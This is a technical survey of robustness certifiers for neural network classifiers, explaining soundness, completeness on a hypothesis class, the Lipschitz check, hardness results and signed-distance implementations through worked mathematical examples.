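# Completeness of robustness certifiers on a hypothesis class: definitions, results and trade-offs

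## What does a robustness certifier promise, and why are fast ones incomplete?

A robustness certifier is a program that tries to prove that no small change to an input can alter a classifier's prediction. Interest in such proofs grew out of adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has modified slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, and that a neural network then misclassifies. An attack program can search for these modifications, but even if it finds none, a stronger attack may still succeed. A proof rules out every attack that stays within the allowed changes to that input. A certifier is complete if it finds a proof whenever the prediction is stable under those changes. Complete certifiers exist, but they may run for hours on a single input, while fast certifiers fail to find proofs for many inputs whose predictions are stable.

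### Scores, predictions and robust inputs

A neural network that sorts inputs into m classes computes a score fᵢ(x) for each class i at input x. The classifier F predicts the class with the highest score, F(x) = argmaxᵢ fᵢ(x), and the margin at x is the highest score minus the second highest. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes. The top two scores are equal there, so the margin is zero. Many score functions f give the same classifier F, and each is called an implementation of F. For example, doubling every score changes f but not F.

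A norm measures the size of a perturbation. The Euclidean norm is straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The maximum norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. For an image whose pixel values run from 0 to 1, a maximum-norm radius of 8/255 lets every pixel change simultaneously by up to 8 of the usual 255 brightness steps. A Euclidean radius instead limits the combined change across all pixels.

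A classifier F is robust at x for a radius ε if F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ < ε. (Some papers write ≤, which matters only for inputs exactly ε from the decision boundary.) The definition doesn't require F(x) to be correct. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that a certificate at a misclassified input shows only that the whole neighbourhood gets the same wrong label. It also distinguishes robustness from certifiability, since a network may be very hard to fool even when there is no practical way to prove it.

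### Soundness, completeness and two regions

*Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (Leino, 2023) represents a certifier as a function cert(f, x, ε) that takes a network f, an input x and a radius ε, and returns 1 or 0. The certifier is sound if it returns 1 only when the network is robust at x. It is complete on every function if it also returns 1 for every robust input of every network. Researchers treat soundness as compulsory and completeness as desirable. The scoring of the annual verification contest illustrates the difference. A correct answer earns 10 points, "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

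If a complete certifier outputs 0, an adversarial example exists. But as Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) stress in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, an incomplete certifier may output 0 only because it stopped before it had a proof.

For a given radius ε, the robust region R(F, ε) is the set of inputs at which F is robust, meaning inputs at least ε away from the decision boundary. The certified region C(f, ε) is the set of inputs for which the certifier returns 1. Soundness means that C(f, ε) lies inside R(F, ε), and completeness concerns how much of R(F, ε) it fills. We write the robust region with F because it depends only on the network's predictions, and the certified region with f because it depends on the implementation. Two networks can make the same predictions everywhere, and so have the same robust region, while the same certifier accepts far more inputs for one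 than for the other.

### The Lipschitz check

One very cheap certifier shows this clearly. A function g has Lipschitz constant K if |g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ K‖x − x′‖ for every pair of inputs, so that K caps how fast g can change. (Strictly, the Lipschitz constant is the smallest such K, and any larger number is an upper bound on it.) Suppose K is valid for the difference between the scores of any two classes. The Lipschitz check then certifies x at radius ε whenever

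margin at x > ε · K.

This follows because if class y has the highest score at x, then f_y exceeds every other score f_j by at least the margin. A perturbation smaller than ε can reduce this difference by less than εK, so the difference stays positive and y still has the highest score.

The check takes one evaluation of the network, because K does not change after training. Brau and colleagues state the same result using the constant L of the whole score vector, which gives a guaranteed Euclidean radius of the margin divided by (√2 · L). Multiplying the constants of the individual layers gives a valid L, but usually one that is far too large. An overestimate shrinks the certified region but keeps the check sound.

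The check is exact for a linear classifier. Suppose two classes have scores f₁(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ and f₂(x) = 5. Their difference is g(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, and the decision boundary is the line where g is zero. In the Euclidean norm, g changes at a rate of at most √(3² + 4²) = 5, so K = 5. At the point (1, 1), class 1 wins with a margin of 2, and the check guarantees every radius below 2/5 = 0.4. The nearest boundary point, (0.76, 0.68), is exactly 0.4 away. The same calculation works at every other point, so the check accepts every input more than ε from the line and none that is nearer.

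In the maximum norm, both coordinates can move by the full amount at once, so K = 3 + 4 = 7 and the guaranteed radius is 2/7, about 0.286, which is again the true distance. A radius of 0.3 is therefore safe at (1, 1) in the Euclidean norm but unsafe in the maximum norm.

We can change the implementation without changing any prediction by adding the term 3 · max(0, g(x) − 10) to the first score. The function max(0, z) is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), the most common building block of neural networks, so this adds one neuron. The new term is zero unless g exceeds 10, where class 1 already wins. Above that threshold, the score difference now climbs four times as steeply, so K rises from 5 to 20. At (1, 1) the margin is still 2, but the guaranteed Euclidean radius falls from 0.4 to 0.1. For ε = 0.3 the check now requires a margin above 6, so every input between 0.3 and 1.2 from the line loses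 its certificate. The steep part begins 2 units from the line, so no perturbation of size 0.3 could move any of those inputs into it.

### The other families of certifier

Interval analysis computes lower and upper bounds for every neuron, layer by layer, starting from the box of allowed inputs. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) ranks it as the fastest bounding method but also the loosest, because the box discards the relation between a ReLU's input and output.

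Convex relaxation encloses the graph of each ReLU in a convex shape, such as a triangle or the space between two straight lines, and bounds the scores over that enclosure. It preserves part of the relation between each ReLU's input and output, so the bounds are tighter but take longer to compute.

Exact search picks a ReLU whose input could have either sign, splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case, and repeats until each case is a linear problem a solver can settle. With n such ReLUs there may be 2ⁿ cases, so modern programs use fast bounds to settle many of them without splitting further. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes this scheme, which is called branch and bound.

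Randomized smoothing has the network classify many copies of the input with Gaussian noise added, predicts the class that wins the majority vote, and computes a certified radius from the vote's margin. The guarantee covers this voting classifier, not the original network, and holds only with high probability. The method also needs so many samples that researchers typically evaluate it on 1% of the ImageNet validation images, as Mangal and colleagues note.

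Interval analysis, convex relaxation and the Lipschitz check are incomplete because they replace the true worst-case margin within the radius with a lower bound on it. A positive bound proves that the prediction is robust, but a negative bound is inconclusive. Suppose a network takes a single number x, has the margin 1.5 − |x|, and computes |x| as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). Within distance 1 of x = 0 the margin never drops below 0.5, so the prediction there is robust. Interval analysis finds that each of the two terms can reach 1 but doesn't track that they never do so together, so it puts the worst margin at 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 and returns 0. The triangle relaxation caps the terms at (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2, which add up to 1, so it certifies the input. On larger networks the triangle relaxation loses information too.

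### Why nobody expects a fast certifier to be complete on every network

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) gave the standard result, which is that deciding whether any input to a ReLU network satisfies a given set of linear constraints on the network's inputs and outputs is NP-complete. Finding an adversarial example in the maximum norm is a problem of this kind, because the input must lie in a given box and some wrong class must outscore the right one. NP-complete problems are the hardest problems whose "yes" answers have short, checkable evidence. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no algorithm solves every instance in time that grows polynomially with the size of the network.

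The argument encodes 3-SAT as a ReLU network. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause joins three variables or their negations by "or". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the negation of q is 1 − q, and a single ReLU evaluates a clause: 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) equals 1 if at least one of the q's is 1, and 0 if none is. The outputs for n clauses can sum to n if and only if the formula has a solution. A program that could always tell quickly whether a network's output can reach a given value would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

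In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired gaps in the original proof. Network inputs are real numbers, so the construction has to force each one close to 0 or 1. The 2017 version fails to do this because it allows x = ½, and when every variable is ½, every clause counts as satisfied, whatever the formula. Sälzer and Lange also strengthen the theorem by proving hardness even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. They trace the difficulty to the ReLUs by showing that the problem is solvable in polynomial time when the number of ReLUs is bounded. The competition that Ladner and colleagues describe uses the construction to catch bugs in verifiers. It includes 100 random formulas encoded as networks, half of them satisfiable, for which the right answer is known in advance.

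Some papers call exact certification NP-complete and others call it coNP-hard because they refer to opposite questions. Whether a counterexample exists is a question in NP, because a "yes" answer has short evidence, namely a list of which ReLUs are on and which are off, from which a linear program recovers the counterexample. A certifier has to establish that no counterexample exists, and this complementary question is in coNP. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) shows that deciding robustness of a ReLU classifier in the maximum norm is coNP-complete. The hardness carries over to the Euclidean norm, but the proof that the problem is in coNP needs linear constraints, which cannot describe a Euclidean ball, so "coNP-hard" is the safer label for Euclidean robustness. The two questions take essentially the same time to solve exactly, because a fast exact method for either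 one answers the other with its output flipped.

Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) prove in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that both forms of hardness hold even for networks only four neurons wide. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) show in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is also NP-hard, even with a single hidden layer. In practice, the Lipschitz check therefore uses an upper bound on this constant.

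All of this concerns the worst case, and particular networks can be much easier to verify. Katz and colleagues tested an aircraft collision-avoidance network with 300 ReLUs, and their search split on far fewer than all of them. The running time still varied enormously. At one input, proving robustness took 6 seconds for a radius of 0.01 and about four hours for a radius of 0.1. Exact search has improved a great deal since, but it still fails regularly. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 contest, ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 robustness checks, each limited to 1,000 seconds. Leino responds to the hardness result by requiring only that, for every decision boundary, the certifier be exact on some implementation of it.

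### Certified training and verified robust accuracy

A certifier can be run on a finished network, but certified training uses it during training. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) describes the usual method, which is to compute lower bounds on the margins over the whole perturbation ball and train the network to reduce the loss at those bounds. This loss is an upper bound on the true worst-case loss, so reducing it makes the network both more robust and easier for that certifier to verify. Adversarial training instead uses the worst perturbation an attack finds, which underestimates the worst-case loss and yields no proof. The best results in certified training currently come from methods built on interval bounds, even though these bounds are loose. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* attributes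 this to interval bounds being easier to optimise.

The usual measure of success is verified robust accuracy, which many papers call "certified accuracy". It is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the certifier certifies. In 2023, Leino put the best deterministic Euclidean results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, at about 60%. Ordinary networks exceeded 95% plain accuracy at the time.

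Verified robust accuracy is a lower bound on the share of inputs for which a network is both correct and robust, and the gap can be wide enough to leave unclear which of two networks is more robust. Ladner and colleagues list two CIFAR-10 networks produced by certified training and tested at a maximum-norm radius of 2/255. The narrower one has a verified robust accuracy of 66.04% and the wider one 60.28%, but the verifier timed out on 6.58% of the test inputs for the narrower network and 14.33% for the wider. The true figure is therefore between 66.04% and 72.62% for the narrower network and between 60.28% and 74.61% for the wider, so either could be the more robust.

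## What does it mean to be complete on a hypothesis class?

A hypothesis class is the set of functions that a model family can express, such as all the functions one network architecture can compute as its weights vary. Leino calls a certifier complete on such a class if every decision boundary in the class has at least one implementation, also in the class, for which the certifier accepts every robust input. The certifier may reject some robust inputs on every other implementation of that boundary.

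In symbols, let H be the class, and let F ∈ H mean that some function in H makes the predictions F. A certifier is complete on H at radius ε if

∀F ∈ H ∃f′ ∈ H: (∀x F(x) = argmaxᵢ f′ᵢ(x)) and C(f′, ε) = R(F, ε).

"For every F in H" ranges over classifiers, so two functions with the same predictions count as one case. "There exists f′ in H" requires only one good implementation, which must come from the same class because training cannot produce a function that the architecture cannot express. The condition in brackets requires f′ to agree with F at every input, so F cannot be swapped for a similar classifier that is easier to certify.

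The last condition requires the certified region of f′ to equal the robust region of F. Since the certifier is sound, we only need to show that every robust input gets a certificate. The condition applies to the whole input space, including parts where no data ever occur.

### A one-dimensional case

Suppose a network takes one number x and predicts class 1 if its score is positive and class 2 if negative. Let the score be f(x) = x for x ≤ 1 and f(x) = 10x − 9 for x > 1. Both pieces equal 1 at x = 1, so they meet there, and the only decision boundary is at x = 0.

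The steep piece gives f a Lipschitz constant of 10. At x = 1 the margin is 1, so the Lipschitz check guarantees a radius of 1/10 = 0.1, although the boundary is one unit away. The function f′(x) = x makes the same predictions everywhere and has constant 1, so at x = 1 the check guarantees the true radius of 1.

For ε = 0.5, the check requires a margin above 5 on f, so it accepts only inputs above 1.4 or below −5 and rejects robust inputs on both sides of the boundary. It rejects more of them on the left, where f is not steep, because it uses a single constant for the whole line. On f′, the check accepts every input more than 0.5 from the boundary.

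So the Lipschitz check is incomplete on the class {f} and complete on the class {f, f′}, though it does no better on f than before. The new function f′ has to differ from f in shape, not just in scale. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, point out that dividing a network's scores by its Lipschitz constant gives a network with constant 1 and the same decision boundary. But f/10 has a margin of only 0.1 at x = 1, so the guaranteed radius is still 0.1.

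Program analysis has a similar problem. *Elusive but Coverable* (2026) reports a warning that seemingly irrelevant changes to a program can alter an analysis's result. Researchers in that field have mostly fixed a program and looked for analyses that are exact on it. The paper belongs to a newer line of work that fixes the analysis and studies the programs on which it is exact. This is closer to Leino's approach.

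### Stronger and weaker requirements

Leino's definition is one of several ways to say that a certifier is exact. These definitions are easier to compare if we distinguish a network from the function it computes. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, say that a network encodes a function if the two have the same output at every input. Just as a classifier can have many score functions, each score function can have many encodings, because networks with different weights can compute the same scores.

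The table runs from the strongest requirement to the weakest.

| Requirement | Where the certifier must be exact |
|---|---|
| Exact on every function | Every network, whatever class it comes from |
| Exact on every function in H | Every network that computes a function in H |
| Exact for some encoding | At least one network for each score function in H |
| Complete on H | At least one score function in H for each classifier in H |
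| Exact for one robust function | One function in H that is correct and robust on the data |

Each requirement implies the one below it, though the last step needs an extra assumption. A certifier that is exact on every network is exact on every network for H, so any encoding of a given function works. If some encoding of each function works, then each classifier has a working implementation, because an encoding reproduces the scores and therefore the predictions. Finally, if H contains a classifier that is correct and robust on the data, completeness on H provides a certifiable implementation of it. The last step fails without this assumption because a hypothesis class of constant classifiers, for example, is easy to certify completely but cannot separate two labels.

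None of these implications runs backwards. The Lipschitz check is exact on every function in {f′}, but not on f.

Interval analysis can succeed on one encoding of a function and fail on another. For example, it is exact on the network that computes the score max(0, x) − 1 with one ReLU. The same score can be written as max(0, 2x) − max(0, x) − 1. For x between 2 and 4, interval analysis of this second encoding gives a lower bound of 4 − 4 − 1 = −1, although the true minimum is 1. It therefore fails to certify x = 3 at radius 1, even though the decision boundary is 2 away.

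The class {f, f′} separates Leino's requirement from the one above it. Any valid Lipschitz bound for f is at least 10 regardless of which network computes f, so changing the encoding doesn't help, and we need a different score function with the same boundary.

Baader and colleagues use a stronger definition than the one in the third row of the table. For each function, it requires a single network on which the relaxation gives exact lower and upper bounds over every box of inputs. For two classes and the maximum norm, exact bounds determine whether the prediction can change (ties aside), so meeting this definition is enough for completeness in Leino's sense. Baader and colleagues show that no finite ReLU network encodes the maximum of two numbers in a way that the triangle relaxation bounds exactly. On the unit square, the relaxation gives the natural network an upper bound of 1.5, although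 the true maximum is 1. An upper bound that is too high may not matter for a classifier that uses only the sign of the score, so their theorem alone does not settle whether the triangle relaxation is complete in Leino's sense.

The last row comes from Mangal and colleagues, who argue that when the certifier takes part in training, not every function in the class needs to be certifiable. Training only needs to be able to reach one function that is robust on the relevant data and that the certifier can check exactly. If a straight line separates the data with enough room on both sides, a linear function meets this weaker requirement, even if the certifier fails on other boundaries in the class. They also warn that such a function can exist without being easy, or even practical, to learn.

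An earlier theorem in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) establishes an even weaker property. It concerns a finite set of points that a classifier can certify using local Lipschitz constants, meaning the steepest slope within the perturbation ball around each point. For any such set, there is another function that makes the same predictions on those points and certifies all of them with one global constant. The proof starts from the fact that certified points with different labels must be more than 2ε apart. It draws the new boundary halfway between neighbouring points with different labels, which leaves each point more than ε from it. The new function may make different predictions away from the chosen points, whereas Leino's 2023 definition preserves the whole boundary and covers every robust input.

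### Certifying a model from its labels alone

Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020), in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, also call a class certifiable, but in a different sense. Their certifier is told only that the classifier belongs to a class H. It can submit inputs and receive labels, but has no access to the network's weights or scores. It estimates the robust loss, which is the probability that a random input is misclassified or has a differently labelled point within the allowed perturbation. H is certifiable if a limited number of sample inputs and queries gives an estimate within any chosen error α, with high probability, for every classifier in H and every data distribution.

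The answer can depend on the norm. Suppose the classifiers split the plane along a straight line and the perturbations fill a diamond around each input (the ball of radius 1 in the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to the coordinates). If the line cuts the diamond, at least one of its four corners is on the opposite side of the line from the centre. Querying the centre and the corners therefore shows whether the input is robust, and a number of samples and queries proportional to 1/α² is enough for the overall estimate.

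Ashtiani and colleagues show that certification is impossible with a Euclidean disc instead of a diamond. Suppose all the data sit at one point, and the certifier has to determine whether the hidden line cuts the disc around it. An opponent can answer each query so that a line that just cuts the disc and a line that just misses it both remain possible. Whenever the certifier stops and gives a verdict, the opponent picks the line that makes it wrong. Their published proof covers deterministic certifiers, and they leave randomized ones to future work.

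The Lipschitz check is exact on the same linear classifiers in the same norm because it uses the scores and the slope. The two results are compatible because they concern certifiers with access to different information. In the query setting, a classifier's implementation makes no difference because all its implementations return the same labels.

Ashtiani and colleagues recover the Euclidean case by allowing some tolerance. The estimate may fall anywhere between the robust losses at radius 1 and radius 1 + γ, give or take the error α. The certifier can then query the corners of a regular polygon that fits between the two circles. Eight corners are enough for a tolerance of 10%, and 23 are enough for 1%. Some classes still cannot be certified, such as the class of classifiers that give label 1 to a single point of the plane and label 0 to all others, because no finite list of queries is sure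 to find that point. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance* (2022) applies the same idea to learning, enlarging the perturbation sets by a factor of 1 + γ.

Under Leino's definition, a certifier is incomplete if it misses any part of the robust region, however small. A tolerant version would require a certificate only for inputs that are robust at the slightly larger radius (1 + γ)ε.

### Does the implementation depend on the radius?

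Leino states the definition "for ε > 0", which can be read two ways. Either each radius may have its own implementation f′, or a single f′ must work for all radii.

The second reading is stricter. For example, suppose the class consists of the functions g_c for c > 0, where g_c(x) equals x between −c and c and stays constant at −c or c outside that range. Each function has its decision boundary at 0 and a Lipschitz constant of 1. At radius ε, the Lipschitz check is exact on g_c if c is larger than ε. If c is smaller than ε, the check certifies nothing, because the margin never exceeds c. So for any given radius, the check is exact on some function in the class, but there is no single function on which it is exact at all radii.

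Leino's proof for the class of all Lipschitz functions satisfies the stricter reading because its score is the distance from the boundary, which doesn't depend on ε. A developer who trains for one fixed radius needs exactness only at that radius. But if the system reports a guaranteed radius for each input, computed as the margin divided by K, this is the true radius for every input only if the implementation is exact at every ε.

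### What happens at ties?

Read literally, the definition gives the wrong result in a few cases involving equality. For f′(x) = x and ε = 0.5, the Lipschitz check with a strict inequality accepts every x with |x| > 0.5. But the robust region also contains 0.5 and −0.5, because Leino counts only perturbations strictly smaller than ε, so the strict check is incomplete even for this function. Leino's proof avoids the problem by also accepting a margin equal to εK, which is still sound for perturbations smaller than ε.

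Mangal and colleagues, like Leino and colleagues in 2021, include perturbations of size exactly ε. An attacker can then reach 0, where the two classes tie, from either 0.5 or −0.5. If the tie goes to class 1, the input 0.5 is robust and −0.5 is not. The Lipschitz check gives the same result for both inputs, so it doesn't match the robust region whether or not it accepts equality. Leino's definition works as intended if perturbations are strictly smaller than ε and the check accepts equality.

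Leino describes the decision boundary as the inputs where any two scores are equal. With three or more classes, this includes ties between losing classes, which causes a further problem. In the certifiable implementation from Leino's proof, the winning class's score is the distance to the boundary and every other score is zero, so the losing classes tie at every input and the whole space would count as boundary. Defining the boundary as the inputs where the predicted class changes removes this problem.

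The same implementation gives every class a score of zero on the boundary. Where classes 2 and 3 meet, software that breaks ties by choosing the lowest-numbered class will output class 1, which the original classifier may never predict there. It is enough to require equal predictions away from the boundary. An input on the boundary is not robust at any radius, so excluding it from the requirement changes neither region.

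Other papers avoid ties by design. Béthune and colleagues assume that each class occupies a closed set within a bounded domain, which forces a gap between the classes and keeps the boundary out of the domain. Leino and colleagues add a "not certified" output, which their network returns at every input on the boundary or within ε of it.

### A larger class can be harder or easier

Exactness on every function in a class carries over to any subclass, but completeness in Leino's sense may not, because both quantifiers in its definition range over H. Shrinking H removes boundaries that need an implementation, but it also removes candidates for f′.

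The one-dimensional functions show that enlarging a class can make a certifier incomplete or restore its completeness. The Lipschitz check is complete on the class {x}. Adding f(x − 5), the kinked function moved five units to the right, makes the check incomplete, because the new boundary at x = 5 has only a bad implementation. Adding the function x − 5 as well makes the check complete again.

The same thing happens with classes that people use. Under the Euclidean norm, compare three nested classes:

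- On linear functions with two classes, the check is complete, as in the earlier example of a straight-line boundary. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) lists the radius for a score w·x + b, which is |w·x + b|/‖w‖, among the exact ones, but only in ideal real-number arithmetic, and separates it from the radius a program actually computes.
- On piecewise-linear functions, it is incomplete. These include boundaries with corners, and the inputs at distance ε from a corner form an arc, while the check can only draw straight edges.
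- On all Lipschitz functions, it is complete. The class now also contains the distance to any such boundary, which has the curved level sets that the check needs.

(The restriction to two classes matters for the first of these. Leino's proof uses a separate Lipschitz constant for each pair of classes, and in that form the check is exact on linear classifiers with any number of classes. With one constant for all pairs, it rejects robust inputs wherever two classes meet at a gentler slope than the steepest pair. If three classes meet at a point at unequal angles, no other linear implementation gets rid of the difference.)

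Completeness on a class therefore does not imply completeness on its subclasses. Every ReLU network with finite weights is a Lipschitz function, but the positive result for Lipschitz functions does not carry over to ReLU networks, because the implementation it relies on may not be a ReLU network. Leino concludes that completeness fails on piecewise-linear networks because of the class, not because a single global Lipschitz constant is too crude.

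### Implementations that store the answer

The definition allows any f′ with the right predictions, so f′ can contain the result of the hard computation that the certifier was supposed to do. For example, if f′ is the distance function, its score at x is the robust radius, and the check only has to compare that radius with ε.

Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, use a more blatant version. They study relaxations that treat several neurons jointly. They prove that for any ReLU network and any convex region of inputs with flat sides, there is another network that has the same outputs on that region and for which the strongest layer-by-layer relaxation gives exact bounds. Their construction finds the original network's true minimum and maximum on the region, then appends a few neurons that clip the output to this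 range. The clipping leaves the actual outputs unchanged but removes any excess from the relaxation's bounds. Mao and colleagues say the transformation is impractical because it uses the exact bounds it is meant to deliver.

The order of the quantifiers is important here too. Mao and colleagues choose the new network after the region, while Baader and colleagues require one network that is exact on every box. The weaker order is so permissive that even interval analysis can satisfy it. On the unit square, the maximum of x₁ and x₂ equals

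1 − max(0, 1 − (x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂))).

Interval analysis gives the inner bracket loose bounds of 0 and 2, but the outer layers tighten these to the exact range, 0 to 1. On the smaller square from 0 to 0.5, the analysis still returns 0 to 1, but the true maximum is 0.5. The network's construction makes the analysis exact for one region only. The result of Mao and colleagues therefore does not by itself show that joint relaxations are stronger than those that treat each neuron separately, although they draw that contrast.

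In Leino's setting, the certifier must be sound on every network it receives, so it can't simply read every margin as a distance. Doing so would be exact on the distance function, but on the kinked function f it would certify a radius of 11 at x = 2, where the true radius is 2. The certifier must therefore verify that the scores don't change too fast, which the Lipschitz check does through K.

The definition also has little content unless the certifier is fixed in advance and must run quickly. Exact search is complete on every class of ReLU networks, because f′ can equal f and exact search accepts every robust input of f. The definition also doesn't limit the size of f′ or the computation needed to find it. If a fast procedure could turn every ReLU network into an equivalent one on which a fast certifier is exact, running the two in sequence would decide robustness quickly for all ReLU networks,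 which is impossible unless P = NP. Assuming P ≠ NP, f′ must therefore be slow to construct or very large for some networks.

### What the certifier, the training and the architecture must each supply

Leino describes the definition as splitting responsibility for completeness among the certifier, the learning algorithm and the architecture. The certifier must be sound on every network and exact on at least one implementation of each boundary. The learning algorithm must find such an implementation of a boundary that classifies the data correctly, so in the one-dimensional example training must arrive at f′ and not f. The architecture must be able to express a certifiable implementation of every boundary it can represent. Otherwise, the certifier will reject robust inputs for some boundaries, however well training goes.

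## Can a single Lipschitz bound certify every robust point?

Leino proves that the Lipschitz check is complete on the class of all Lipschitz functions, meaning all functions with a finite Lipschitz constant. This holds even though the check uses one constant K for the whole input space, and so treats the scores around every input as if they could fall as fast as they do at their steepest point.

### The proof

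Take any classifier F in the class, and let d(x) be the distance from x to its decision boundary. Leino's implementation f′ gives the predicted class the score d(x) and every other class the score zero:

f′ᵢ(x) = d(x) if F(x) = i, and f′ᵢ(x) = 0 otherwise.

Away from the boundary, d(x) is positive, so f′ predicts the same class as F. The runner-up class always has a score of zero, so the margin at x is d(x).

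We need the Lipschitz constant of the difference between two scores, f′ⱼ − f′ᵢ. To find it, we compare the change in this difference between any two inputs x and x′ with the distance ‖x − x′‖.

Suppose first that x and x′ have the same label. If that label is neither i nor j, the difference is zero at both inputs. Otherwise it changes by |d(x) − d(x′)|. Let x be the input farther from the boundary, and let a be the boundary point nearest to x′. Then

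d(x) ≤ ‖x − a‖ ≤ ‖x − x′‖ + ‖x′ − a‖ = ‖x − x′‖ + d(x′).

The first step holds because a lies on the boundary, and the second is the triangle inequality. Subtracting d(x′) from both ends shows that the change is at most ‖x − x′‖.

Now suppose that x and x′ have different labels. The change is then at most d(x) + d(x′), and it reaches this value if one label is j and the other is i. The straight segment from x to x′ must cross the boundary at some point a, so

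d(x) + d(x′) ≤ ‖x − a‖ + ‖a − x′‖ = ‖x − x′‖.

Every score difference therefore has Lipschitz constant K = 1. The margin at x is d(x), so the check accepts x exactly when d(x) ≥ ε.

These are exactly the robust inputs. If d(x) ≥ ε, no perturbation smaller than ε reaches the boundary, so the prediction cannot change. If d(x) < ε, there is a boundary point strictly within the radius, and some input next to it has a different label. (A classifier that predicts the same class everywhere has no boundary, so d(x) is undefined. Giving that class a constant score of 1 and the others zero makes K = 0, and the check accepts every input.)

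Since f′ does not depend on ε, the margin divided by K is the true robust radius at every input. If the Lipschitz check on f′ rejects an input, that input is not robust, so no sound certifier, however much computation it uses, can accept it on any implementation of F.

### A circular boundary

Consider points in the plane with length |x| at most 5, and let the decision boundary be the circle of radius 2 around the origin. The score q(x) = |x|² − 4 is positive outside the circle and negative inside. Its slope is 2|x|, which reaches 10 at the outer edge, so the Lipschitz constant is K = 10. At |x| = 3 the margin is 5, so the check guarantees a radius of 5/10 = 0.5, although the circle is 1 away.

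The score s(x) = |x| − 2 has the same sign as q everywhere and a Lipschitz constant of 1. At |x| = 3 its margin is 1, so the check guarantees the true radius.

Factoring q as (|x| − 2)(|x| + 2) shows that the guaranteed radius from the first score is the true distance multiplied by (|x| + 2)/10. That factor is 70% at the outer edge, about 40% near the circle and 20% at the centre. For ε = 0.5, the check requires a margin of at least 5. The margin inside the circle never exceeds 4, so the check certifies nothing there, although every input within 1.5 of the centre is robust. Outside the circle, it misses the robust inputs between 2.5 and 3 from the centre. Altogether, it accepts 76% of the robust region by area.

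A local Lipschitz constant, which bounds the slope only within the perturbation ball, recovers part of the lost radius. Around an input with |x| = 3, the slope within a ball of radius r is at most 2(3 + r). The margin of 5 is enough as long as r · 2(3 + r) < 5, which gives a certified radius of about 0.68. This is better than 0.5 but short of 1. Changing the score from q to s increases the certified radius more than using a local constant does, and for s the local constant is no smaller than the global one.

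### The choice of norm and constant

The proof uses only the triangle inequality and the fact that distances add up along a straight segment. Both hold in every norm, so the theorem also holds for maximum-norm perturbations, provided d is the maximum-norm distance.

An implementation that is exact in one norm may be inexact in another. In the maximum norm, the score |x| − 2 has Lipschitz constant √2, because moving both coordinates by t can change |x| by √2 · t. At the point (3, 0), the check guarantees a radius of only 1/√2 (about 0.71), although the true maximum-norm distance to the circle is 1.

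The guaranteed distance also depends on which constant the check uses. The proof needs the constant of each score difference, but some checks use cruder quantities. The basic check that Leino and colleagues proposed in 2021 adds the constants of the two scores. Both are 1 on f′, so the check divides the margin by 2 and guarantees only half the true distance. They also give a tighter version that uses the constant of the difference. The formula from Brau and colleagues uses the constant of the whole score vector, so it divides the margin by √2 and guarantees about 71% of the true distance.

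With two classes, a different implementation removes this loss. It gives class 1 the score s/2 and class 2 the score −s/2, where s is the signed distance to the boundary, positive in class 1 and negative in class 2. The margin is still the distance, but each score now changes half as fast, and all three versions of the check become exact.

### Signed distance functions

The function s is the signed distance function of the boundary. Computer graphics uses such functions to describe a surface as the set of points where they are zero. *The Signed Distance Function* (Boczko and Young, 2005) proposed them for classification, to improve accuracy rather than robustness. The method learns the distance to the boundary instead of a function that only indicates the class. On problems with a linear boundary, it made on average 50% fewer errors than standard support vector machines.

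A score with Lipschitz constant 1 is zero on its decision boundary and changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, so, as Brau and colleagues note, its absolute value at x is at most d(x), the distance from x to the boundary. For two classes, an implementation is therefore exact at every radius only if its score difference is the signed distance multiplied by a constant.

Béthune and colleagues had already used signed distance functions to answer the objection that a small Lipschitz constant limits what a classifier can express. They prove that for any two-class classifier with closed classes on a bounded domain, some function with Lipschitz constant 1 makes the same predictions and has a slope of exactly 1 almost everywhere. The slope is undefined where several boundary points are equally near, such as at the centre of a circular boundary. The Lipschitz constraint therefore limits how steep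 the score can be, but not the shape of the decision boundary.

Their experiments support this. They fitted a network with Lipschitz constant 1 to the signed distance function of a Koch snowflake, a jagged, nearly fractal curve. They also trained such a network to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, after randomly assigning the labels.

A signed distance function also makes the smallest attack easy to find. Béthune and colleagues show that moving x by −s(x) times the gradient of s reaches the nearest boundary point in one step. In the circle example, the gradient at (3, 0) is (1, 0) and the score is 1, so the step ends at (2, 0).

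A score can have slope 1 almost everywhere and still not equal the distance to the boundary. On a line, for example, a score can rise from 0 at x = 0 to 1, fall back to 0.5 at x = 1.5 and then rise again, always with slope 1 or −1. The score at x = 1.5 is then 0.5, although the boundary at 0 is 1.5 away. Brau and colleagues show that if the score is smooth and has slope 1 throughout a region containing the boundary, it equals the signed distance near the boundary.

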